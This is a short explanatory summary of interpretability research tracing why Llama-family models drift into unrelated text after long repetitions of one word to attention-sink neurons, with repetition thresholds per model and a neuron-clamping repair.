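Several language models eventually switch to unrelated text when asked to repeat one word many times. Yona and colleagues, working mainly with Llama 2, trace this failure to the mechanism that creates attention sinks.

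In that model's first layer, tokens attend mostly to tokens different from themselves. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector. Later parts of the model can use this output to detect the first token. In the next layer, a few neurons respond to it by adding a very large vector at that position, which makes the position an attention sink.

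A long run of one token can produce the same mark. The copies share one value vector, so the weighted average approaches that vector as their share of the attention grows. Suppose three other tokens come before the run, each with an attention score 5 higher than a copy's. The last copy still gives these three tokens 50% of its attention after 450 copies, 31% after 1,000 and 10% after 4,000. Once their share is small enough, the neurons respond to the copies as they would to a first token and turn them into sinks as well.

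Creating sinks took 450 repetitions in the first Llama 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Switching off the responsible neurons removed the very large vectors both at the first token and among the repeated tokens, confirming that these neurons cause them.

This also suggested a repair that preserves the normal sink. For every token after the first, the researchers set the neuron to its value at the second token, where it is normally inactive. Scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points in each of three models.

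The explanation is incomplete. Some words never produced sinks in Llama 2, however often they occurred, and the first layer worked differently in the other models. The repair also doesn't prevent the convergence that Yona and colleagues prove for long repetitions.

In this failure, the repeated tokens first gain attention because there are many of them, and then, once they become sinks, because their attention scores are high. This happens within a few thousand tokens, far fewer than the general theorems require for trained models. However, the experiments measured internal vectors and attention, and didn't test whether every possible prefix leads to the same next token, so they don't establish that the repetitions overwhelm these models.
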